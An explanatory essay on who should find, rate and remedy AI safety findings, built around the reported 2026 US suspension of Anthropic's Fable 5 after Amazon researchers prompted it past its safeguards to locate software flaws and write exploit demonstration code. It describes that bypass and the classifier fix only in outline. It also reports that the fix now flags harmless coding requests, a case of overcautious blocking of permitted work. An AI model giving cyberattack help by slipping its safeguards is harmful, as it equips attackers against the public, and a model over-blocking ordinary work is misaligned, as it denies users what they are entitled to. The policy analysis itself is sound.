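# Separating who finds an AI risk, who judges its severity and who decides the remedy

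## Who are the parties to an AI safety finding, and what does each do?

An AI safety finding is a claim, backed by evidence, that an AI model does something harmful, or can be made to, under stated conditions. For instance, a finding might be that a chatbot gives usable help with a cyberattack when a user words the request in a certain way. Once a finding is reported, someone has to establish whether it is true, judge how serious it is, and decide what to do about it. AI companies, outside researchers and governments all do parts of this work, with little agreement on who should do which part. The disagreement became acute in June 2026, when the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers and imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. Anthropic then suspended the model for all users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of these events,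 disputes that the problem was serious.

### Some vocabulary

Many of the findings that worry governments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as one that is at most a year behind the best systems on a wide range of standard tests. An unchanged model can therefore leave the category because competitors have released better ones.

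Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from giving harmful help. Companies limit who may use the model, train it to decline dangerous requests, and add filters, often smaller AI systems called classifiers, that block requests or answers that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it unblocks only a specific behaviour, and universal if it unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

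Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Evaluators, roughly speaking, aim to measure the model instead. Evaluation is the broader term, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release.

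*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms consistently extract harmful behaviour from frontier systems, although red teams also miss things. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. A government therefore learns little from the fact that somebody has jailbroken a frontier model. It still needs to know what the jailbreak unlocks and how much that matters.

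### Three jobs and four parties

The model owner is the company that developed the model and controls access to it. The finder produces the finding, and may be a tester on the model owner's staff, a rival company, an academic, a government laboratory or an employee who speaks up. The assessor judges whether the finding is correct and how severe it is. The decision-maker has the power to do nothing, require a fix, restrict access, or suspend or permanently withdraw the model.

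Every finding has a finder and an owner from the start, but not necessarily an assessor. Usually the finder, the owner and a government each form a view of the severity, and the view that prevails belongs to whoever has the power to act on it. Although these three parties are separate, none is an obvious neutral judge.

The owner knows the model best and has the most to lose from an unfavorable verdict. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, because the company deciding when its own system is too risky to release is also pursuing capability, speed and market position.

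Finders have a stake in the outcome too. A researcher who has spent months on a jailbreak would like it to matter, and a company that finds a risk may have commercial ties to the owner that affect its judgment in ways that are hard to predict. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, as *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) notes, and it also offers Anthropic's models through its cloud business. Amazon might therefore play a finding down to protect its investment, or play it up to protect its own customers. An outsider cannot tell which, and that uncertainty is enough to rule Amazon out as the assessor.

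The remaining party, the government, also produces findings, which complicates its role as a referee. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. The Commerce Department also imposed the export controls on Fable 5, as Fortune reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). One department can therefore both test models and restrict them, and it answers to an administration that has its own quarrels with the company concerned.

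Besides the problem of bias, severity is hard to judge because different parties hold the relevant facts. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which no single actor can see both what led to a harm and the harm itself. The owner may have a record of what its model wrote but not of what the user did with it. Outsiders without a conflict of interest often lack the access they need to assess the risk, and without it they are not much better than a biased assessor who can see the evidence.

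### Three disputes about one finding

People who argue about a finding are often arguing about different things. For example, suppose a security researcher reports that a model gives complete instructions for opening a common make of electronic hotel lock if the user presents the request as dialogue for a play. She got the instructions in 14 of 20 attempts.

The researcher and the owner may disagree about whether the result reproduces. The owner runs her prompts 20 times and gets the instructions twice. This can happen without either side being dishonest, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the owner may have adjusted a filter in the meantime, and the two may disagree about what counts as "complete". They can settle this by fixing the model version, the settings and the definition of success, and having the test run again, preferably by someone else. This requires the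 researcher to hand over her method. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's industry ministry, ISED, recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to replicate a result where feasible.

Now suppose that both sides accept the 14 out of 20. How severe is it? Severity here means how much harm the finding makes likely, compared with what is possible without the model. The owner points to a locksmiths' forum where anybody can read the same method. The researcher replies that the forum posts leave out the difficult step. This quarrel is about the comparison and not about the model, and more runs of the same prompts will not end it. An uplift study could. In such a study one group attempts a task with the model and another group attempts it with, say, an ordinary search engine, and the researchers compare how often each succeeds:

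uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 33 of 100 novices open the lock with the model's help and 30 of 100 manage it with a search engine, the uplift is 3 percentage points. If only 2 of 100 manage it with a search engine, the uplift is 31 points. The model has behaved in exactly the same way in both cases. (This measures only half of what matters, since severity also depends on how bad an opened hotel door is.)

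*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current practice, in which red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and reports seldom include a baseline for what motivated people could do with conventional tools. As a result, finders tend to report a risk without measuring its severity.

The baseline also moves over time. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that make a model useful for cyberattacks. It has four components: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. To illustrate the first, the company imagined a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, in December 2021, and assumed that no other tool could find it then. The same output would score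 zero on that component today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The fourth component, discoverability, complicates replication. A technique gets the lowest score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the highest if it is public, so a finder who publishes her prompts to let everyone check the result also makes the finding more severe. Someone therefore has to be able to check it in private. The draft comes from a model owner, though Anthropic has worked on it with other companies and invites criticism. According to the draft, the industry has no agreed scale yet.

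The last dispute is over whether the remedy is proportionate. Suppose everyone agrees that the hotel-lock result reproduces and that the uplift is 31 points. The owner could block the prompt, which would also turn away some honest locksmiths, or reserve questions about locks for verified professionals. A government could suspend the model for every user until the owner fixes the problem, or leave the model alone and press the lock's manufacturer to replace the locks. Choosing among these means weighing the interests of hotel guests who might be burgled against those of locksmiths and of the many users who have never asked about a lock but would lose the model in a suspension. An experiment can't settle that choice, and making it also takes legal authority, which even a good laboratory lacks.

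Taking a position on one of these questions doesn't commit anyone to a position on the next. Arguing "It works, so take the model down" leaves out the question of severity and most of the question of remedy. "Other models do it too" is relevant to severity but doesn't refute the result. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic made two objections that a reader could accept or reject independently. It argued that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that a narrow potential jailbreak is no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

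The three questions also call for different qualifications. Reproducing a result requires technical skill and access to the model, judging its severity requires someone who knows the safeguards and the people who might try to get past them, and choosing a remedy requires someone who is accountable to the public. Even if everyone involved were honest, one body would probably not be best at all three.

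### When one party holds several jobs

The main advantages of combining jobs are speed and expertise, so people who do it are not always acting in bad faith. But a person with a stake in one job tends to let it influence their work in the next.

| Combination | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The owner finds, judges and decides | Full access to the model; quick fixes | The company that pays for a high rating sets the rating, and outsiders cannot check it |
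| The government finds, judges and decides | Legal power; access to secret intelligence | Nobody tests a mistaken or politically convenient judgement before it takes effect |
| The finder also judges severity | Nobody knows the technique better | The finder has a reputation, and perhaps a business, riding on a high rating |
| The assessor also decides the remedy | One step fewer when time is short | The assessor picks the remedy and then rates the severity to fit |

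The bottom row is the least intuitive. An assessor who fears the backlash from a suspension has a reason to rate a finding moderate, and one who wants a suspension has a reason to rate it critical. Formally separating the severity rating from the choice of remedy may not solve this, because if a "critical" rating automatically triggers a suspension, whoever gives the rating has in effect chosen the remedy.

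The law has long opposed such arrangements under the rule that nobody should be judge in their own case. The rule appears in a Roman imperial decree of 376, and the English judge Edward Coke turned it into a maxim in the seventeenth century. In Bonham's Case (1610), he ruled that the College of Physicians could not judge a case to which it was a party. Courts have since applied the rule to judges who are not parties. In 1852 the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, should not have heard a canal company's case while he owned shares in the company, though nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him. In Williams v. Pennsylvania (2016), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to a former prosecutor. Ronald Castille had approved a man's capital prosecution as district attorney and later, as Pennsylvania's chief justice, declined to step aside from the man's appeal. The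 Court held by five to three that he should have stepped aside, as the ABA Journal reported in *DA-turned-justice violated due process by refusing to recuse in inmate's appeal*.

An owner that rates a finding against its own model is in the position of the College of Physicians. An assessor with shares in an AI company is in Lord Cottenham's position, and a finder who then rates the severity is in Castille's. The comparison is loose, because a company that tests and repairs its own product is not holding a trial, and nobody would want it to stop. The maxim starts to apply when the company's own rating is the reason nobody else acts, or when a government takes a product away from its users because of the government's rating. Lawyers do not treat the maxim as absolute either; the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has called it "an exaggerated and misleading half-truth".

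### Degrees of separation

A separation of functions is a rule that bars one person or body from doing two of the jobs in the same case. How much it achieves depends on how independent the two holders actually are of each other.

The mildest form of separation gives the jobs to different staff in one organisation. Many US federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, both bring cases and judge them, and the law requires them to keep the staff who do each job apart. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it, or a factually related one, or advise on either decision. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), the employee who hears the evidence may not report to the investigators either. Both groups still report to the same agency heads. The opinion in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (OpenJurist) notes that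 the Commission ultimately decides whether a company did what the Commission accused it of. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, a law review article, argues that the reasoning in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* should change the rules on when agency officials must step aside.

An AI company with separate safety and product teams has the same mild form of separation, generally without a statute to support it. Brundage and colleagues mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

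Moving the assessor into a different organisation removes the shared boss but may leave the assessor dependent on the developer. AI developers typically let outsiders see non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, describes third-party assessments in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* as something its member firms use "where appropriate". An evaluator who hopes for another contract therefore depends on the developer's judgement of what is appropriate.

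In the strongest version, someone other than the owner or the decision-maker also appoints and funds the assessor, so that neither can dismiss the assessor or cut the budget after an unwelcome verdict. Brundage and colleagues go partway towards this. They propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people observe a cooling-off period when moving between AI companies and auditing firms, and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

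Risk management standards generally call for independent review in broad terms but give limited guidance on how to secure it, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). For frontier models, the hardest part is probably getting access to the model. Even an assessor with a public budget and a fixed term cannot rerun the hotel-lock test if the owner withholds the model, so the rules that protect the assessor's post and funding must also cover access.

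## What happened when the US government suspended Claude Fable 5?

When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, there was no independent assessor to receive their report. Amazon told Anthropic, then a member of the US cabinet, and by the following evening the government had restricted the model. It is still partly unclear who judged how severe the finding was in that time, and on what evidence.

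### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government did not object.

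Officials already had reasons to distrust Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", and the administration had responded by designating it a supply chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also relays a Washington Post report about Glasswing. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, which would mean that part of the government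 wanted the remedy before anyone had made the finding.

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 in its first days found a way to prompt it to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, the same method also led it to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. It is unclear whether the researchers were testing on their own initiative. Fortune cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

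On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he added that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him, including those from other companies. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

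Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both sides agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the models voluntarily. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access either model in any country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. Fable 5 was offline.

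### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Ten days later Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios could not establish exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

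Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, although it is the version with fewer safeguards. Presumably the government accepted this because it knew who the Mythos 5 users were. With a public model it had to rely on the safeguards, and Anthropic spent those two weeks training a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the suspension at 18 days.

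### The government's case

Much of the government's case rests on what Anthropic itself says about the model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the general public. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in June 2026 that an earlier Mythos model was the first to complete both of the test ranges UK AISI uses to measure hacking ability. With Fable 5, only the safeguards keep the public from using those abilities, and Amazon had found a way past some of them within two days of the launch. On 11 June, nobody could be sure how much more a malicious user could do with the same technique. If such a user could do much more, losing the model for a few weeks would have been far less harmful than a successful attack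 on a bank.

Officials also say they tried persuasion first. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have imposed them if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" and had not dismissed the finding as isolated. On this account, Anthropic judged a finding against its own product to be minor, and the government had to either accept that judgement or override it.

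There is much less public evidence that the bypass was serious. Sacks said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but the administration does not seem to have published an assessment to support this. An official told Axios that other companies' models posed no such threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That argument is about what the model can do without its safeguards, so it justifies suspending Fable 5 only if the bypass gave users those abilities, or might have.

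Fortune also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If true, this would make the finding far more urgent. But Semafor could not determine how the government came to suspect this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic accepts that the technique worked but disputes how much it helped anyone. It reports that when it tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones could find the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration for the one piece of exploit code, and it lists eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave people almost no ability to do the tasks in Amazon's report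 beyond what they already had with available models.

Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards blocked ordinary work because it set the classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon's technique got through only requests within this margin, not dangerous ones.

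Anthropic also said in its statement of 12 June that, before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It did not object to the government having the power to block models. Rozenshtein notes that days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing for such a power over models that third-party assessment had shown to pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic complained that the government had not followed such a process. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and up to then the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

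These are good arguments, but they come from the model's owner. The comparison with weaker models also covers only what Amazon's researchers tried, so it doesn't rule out that the technique could have drawn something worse out of Fable 5. Anthropic's description of the finding grew over time. On 12 June it mentioned a demonstration in which the technique identified a few known, minor flaws. It didn't mention the exploit code until its longer account of 30 June.

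### What people outside the dispute checked

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report during the first days of the dispute. Anthropic gave it to her privately and asked for her opinion, which she published in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She concluded that the model had done what defenders need it to do every day, that this was not a bypass, and that trying to stop it would only make the model worse for defence.

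Moussouris is well qualified to say so. She co-wrote the international standards for reporting and handling software flaws, and she sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. But Anthropic chose her, and she already had firm views after spending years negotiating to exempt defensive security work from export controls. In her post, she gives her reading of the paper and reports no tests of her own.

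Her selection may have inflamed the dispute. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested as much and said that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on whether she read the paper correctly, but when one party picks the reviewer, the other has an easy excuse to ignore the review. An expert whom both had accepted beforehand would have been harder to dismiss.

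Her technical prediction was half right. Anthropic did block the technique, in over 99% of cases by its own count, but the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, the sort of damage she had warned about.

About 100 security professionals, including people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that models of the Mythos class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wrote that security experts were already using other models, including open-source ones, to audit software, and that several models, including the Chinese Kimi 2.7, could review code for flaws much as Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's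 paper, so their letter can't confirm what the technique did, but it is useful evidence about what attackers and defenders could already do without Fable 5. The letter's argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 outperforms every other model at this work.

That leaves CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which had both the technical skill and access to the model. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement, so the public knows its verdict only through Anthropic, the company whose safeguards it tested. Even taken at face value, the verdict is about the safeguards as a whole and does not settle how severe Amazon's finding was, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

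Nobody outside the dispute seems to have published a rerun of Amazon's tests or of Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. Someone with the report and access to the models could repeat both fairly cheaply.

### The legal instrument

Lutnick told Anthropic in an "is informed" letter that it now needed a licence to export the two models. He did not order the company to switch anything off. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can send such a letter to a single company in confidence. The licence requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

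The department cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b). Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the bureau may require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran, North Korea or a few other countries. BIS reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic was unlikely to get one.

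Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported abilities give a factual basis to the worry about foreign military intelligence. But the letter covered every foreign national in the world, and the firm says no earlier requirement on these grounds was this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

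The other ground is a statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Secretary impose interim controls on emerging technologies, including by informing a single person that an export needs a licence. In the U.S. Code, however, this power extends to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a) describes a process in which departments including Defense, Energy and State identify technologies essential to national security. They must allow a public comment period and consider how far the technology has developed abroad and whether controls would limit its spread.

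Anthropic and the security experts raised questions similar to those last two when they pointed to Chinese models. It is unclear whether anyone had put those questions through that process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The department could perhaps argue that an earlier identification of a broader class of technology covers both models.

Both grounds also assume that a company exports its model when a foreigner uses it, which is doubtful. When a user in Toronto gets an answer from the model, its weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. American law does treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In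 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could reasonably reply, as Just Security argues, that a foreign adversary doesn't need the weights if it can ask the model for, say, missile guidance code. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which is broad enough that some of a model's answers might qualify. Partly for this reason, Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The *Harvard Law Review* essay is more sceptical, because the government's letter was about the models rather than particular answers.

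Normally a court would resolve this, but Congress has made that difficult. With two exceptions, 50 U.S.C. 4821(a) exempts the department's export control functions from the core of the Administrative Procedure Act, sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5. Section 553 requires notice and comment for new rules. Section 554 contains the rule, discussed earlier, that keeps an agency's investigators out of its decisions in formal hearings. Sections 701 to 706 give people the right to challenge an agency in court. The 1979 export law had a similar exemption, and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, concluded that licensing decisions under that law were "final and unreviewable".

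This does not necessarily bar every lawsuit, since a plaintiff can still argue that the department went beyond what the statute allows. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on these grounds on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argues in its complaint that the directive exceeds the Export Control Reform Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. No ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears to have been reported, and with the controls gone, the court may find nothing left to decide.

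### Who held which job

| Party | Jobs in the case | Other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Finder | Investor in Anthropic; sells Anthropic's models through its cloud; supplies it with computing power; develops models of its own |
| Anthropic | Model owner; judged severity; chose the outside reviewer; built the fix | Planned stock market listing; legal fight with the Pentagon |
| Katie Moussouris | Reviewed the finding | Asked by Anthropic; adviser to the Commerce Department; long-standing critic of broad export controls on security work |
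| Commerce Department | Judged severity; decided the remedy; judged the fix; tested safeguards through CAISI | Belongs to an administration in dispute with Anthropic |

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. A long suspension would have hurt Anthropic, but a weaker Anthropic would have helped Amazon's own models. Amazon was also one of the first Glasswing partners, so it knew what a Mythos model could do and had systems of its own to protect. None of this shows that Jassy acted in bad faith. He appears to have raised the matter in passing, and Amazon stepped back from the negotiations afterwards. The problem is that Amazon, with all these interests, took its finding straight to people with the power to act on it, without an independent assessor reviewing it first.

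In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. On paper, the department keeps the assessor and the decision-maker apart, but in the reported testimony Kessler did not say that CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before Lutnick signed the letter. If CAISI had examined it, and had thought as well of the old safeguards as Anthropic says it does, Lutnick would have been acting against the impression of his own testers, or at least on something they had not weighed.

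Kessler also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the letter. State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval. More people may have taken part in the decision, though they all worked for the same president. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that White House officials, including Bessent, decided to cut off access and that President Trump then approved the decision.

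Sacks denied that the controls had any connection with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the controls were a legal campaign against one company or extreme caution about national security. A published assessment by someone not involved in choosing the remedy would have given him a way to tell.

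The Commerce Department then decided when the problem was over. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*). No statute requires a company to get a public AI model approved. But on 26 June, before the controls ended, OpenAI released its next models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request.

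Members of Congress from both parties questioned this approach. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing open rules that apply to everyone. Another member asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate, since the president's executive order of 2 June sets up only a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the scheme.

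## Why does it matter who judges how serious a risk is?

Anthropic called a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards minor, while the Commerce Department treated the same bypass as an emergency. They had different information but might well have disagreed even with the same information, because their incentives differed. A needless suspension would hurt Anthropic far more than it would hurt the officials who ordered it, and the public would blame those officials for an attack they could have prevented.

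### One risk, three thresholds

Suppose a finding suggests that a model is dangerous, and somebody has to decide whether to withdraw it. Let p be the probability that the risk is real, H the harm that withdrawal would prevent if it is, and C the cost of withdrawal, including what users lose. Withdrawing the model is worth it on average if

p × H > C

or, equivalently, if p is greater than C ÷ H. If H is 1,000 and C is 100, in whatever unit, society should withdraw the model once p exceeds 10%.

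Suppose the owner decides. It bears all of C, because it loses the revenue and its users blame it for the interruption. It might bear only a fifth of H, because most of the victims would be strangers with little hope of getting compensation from it. Its threshold is then 100 ÷ 200, or 50%. A government official may be in the opposite position. If she leaves the model up and an attack follows, she gets the blame for all the harm, but if she withdraws it, she may bear only 5% of C. Her threshold is then 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%.

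| Who decides | Share of C | Share of H | Threshold | If p is 20% | If p is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | Withdraw | Keep |
| Owner | 100 | 200 | 50% | Keep | Keep |
| Official | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | Withdraw | Withdraw |

When p is 20%, the owner saves 100 by keeping a model whose expected harm is 200, so society loses 100 on average. When p is 2%, the official spends 100 of other people's money to avoid an expected harm of 20, so society loses 80 on average. The two will disagree for any p between 0.5% and 50%, even if both are honest and agree exactly on the evidence.

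These shares are invented, and real ones vary. An owner that fears lawsuits or a scandal bears more of H, and an official whose government is counting on AI for economic growth bears more of C, so the official may sometimes be the more lenient. H also covers only the harm that a withdrawal would prevent. If attackers could switch to other models, so that withdrawal prevented only 80 of the 1,000, it would not be worth 100 even if the risk were certain. Anthropic argued along these lines when it claimed that weaker models could do the same tasks. If that was right, suspending Fable 5 achieved little, even though the bypass worked.

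A law requiring everyone to use the 10% threshold wouldn't solve the problem if the party applying it also estimated p. An owner that privately puts p at 20% can report 8% and keep the model up, and an official who believes p is 2% can report 12% and take it down. To an outsider, both appear to have followed the rule and to disagree only about the risk.

People can bias a risk estimate without lying. The estimated probability that a jailbreak leads to an attack is often the product of several guesses, such as how likely attackers are to discover the technique, get something usable from it, and succeed in using it. Someone who fears a high estimate and lowers each of these three guesses by a quarter turns 20% into about 8%.

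If an independent assessor supplies the 20% estimate, the owner has to argue openly that a 20% risk is acceptable. The owner may have a good argument, for instance that hospitals depend on the model and C is much higher than 100, but others can now examine it. In principle, a long record of estimates would also expose a biased assessor, since about 8% of the risks rated at 8% should turn out to be real. But there are too few cases involving frontier models for this check, and once a model is withdrawn, nobody learns what would have happened if it had stayed available.

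### What finders stand to gain

Finders usually bear little of C. Suppose a company pays a $20,000 bounty (a reward for reporting a flaw) for any finding it rates as serious, and writing one up takes a researcher $500 worth of time. On average, she profits from submitting anything with more than a 2.5% chance of getting that rating. Reputation gives her a similar incentive, because only a severe flaw gets her a conference talk. A rival company is a more extreme case, because it gains customers from a withdrawal. Its C is therefore negative, and it would favour withdrawal even if p were zero.

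Other finders have reasons to keep quiet. An employee may risk her career by reporting a danger that she thinks is probably real, and an investor in the model's owner loses money when the model goes offline. Amazon was both a rival and an investor, so it had incentives both to report a danger and to keep quiet.

A finder's bias does limited damage if somebody else rates the finding. A researcher with a 2.5% threshold will send in many weak reports, which waste the assessor's time, but she will withhold very few real ones. Rewarding finders generously is therefore compatible with distrusting their severity ratings.

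### Auditors whom polluters hire

The best evidence on what happens when the inspected party picks and pays the inspector comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hired themselves, as AI developers generally hire their outside evaluators. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. At most factories, taking all the measurements cost well over that, so many auditors were probably skipping some.

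The experiment covered 473 factories. In about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed how the audit worked:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees.
- They sent engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

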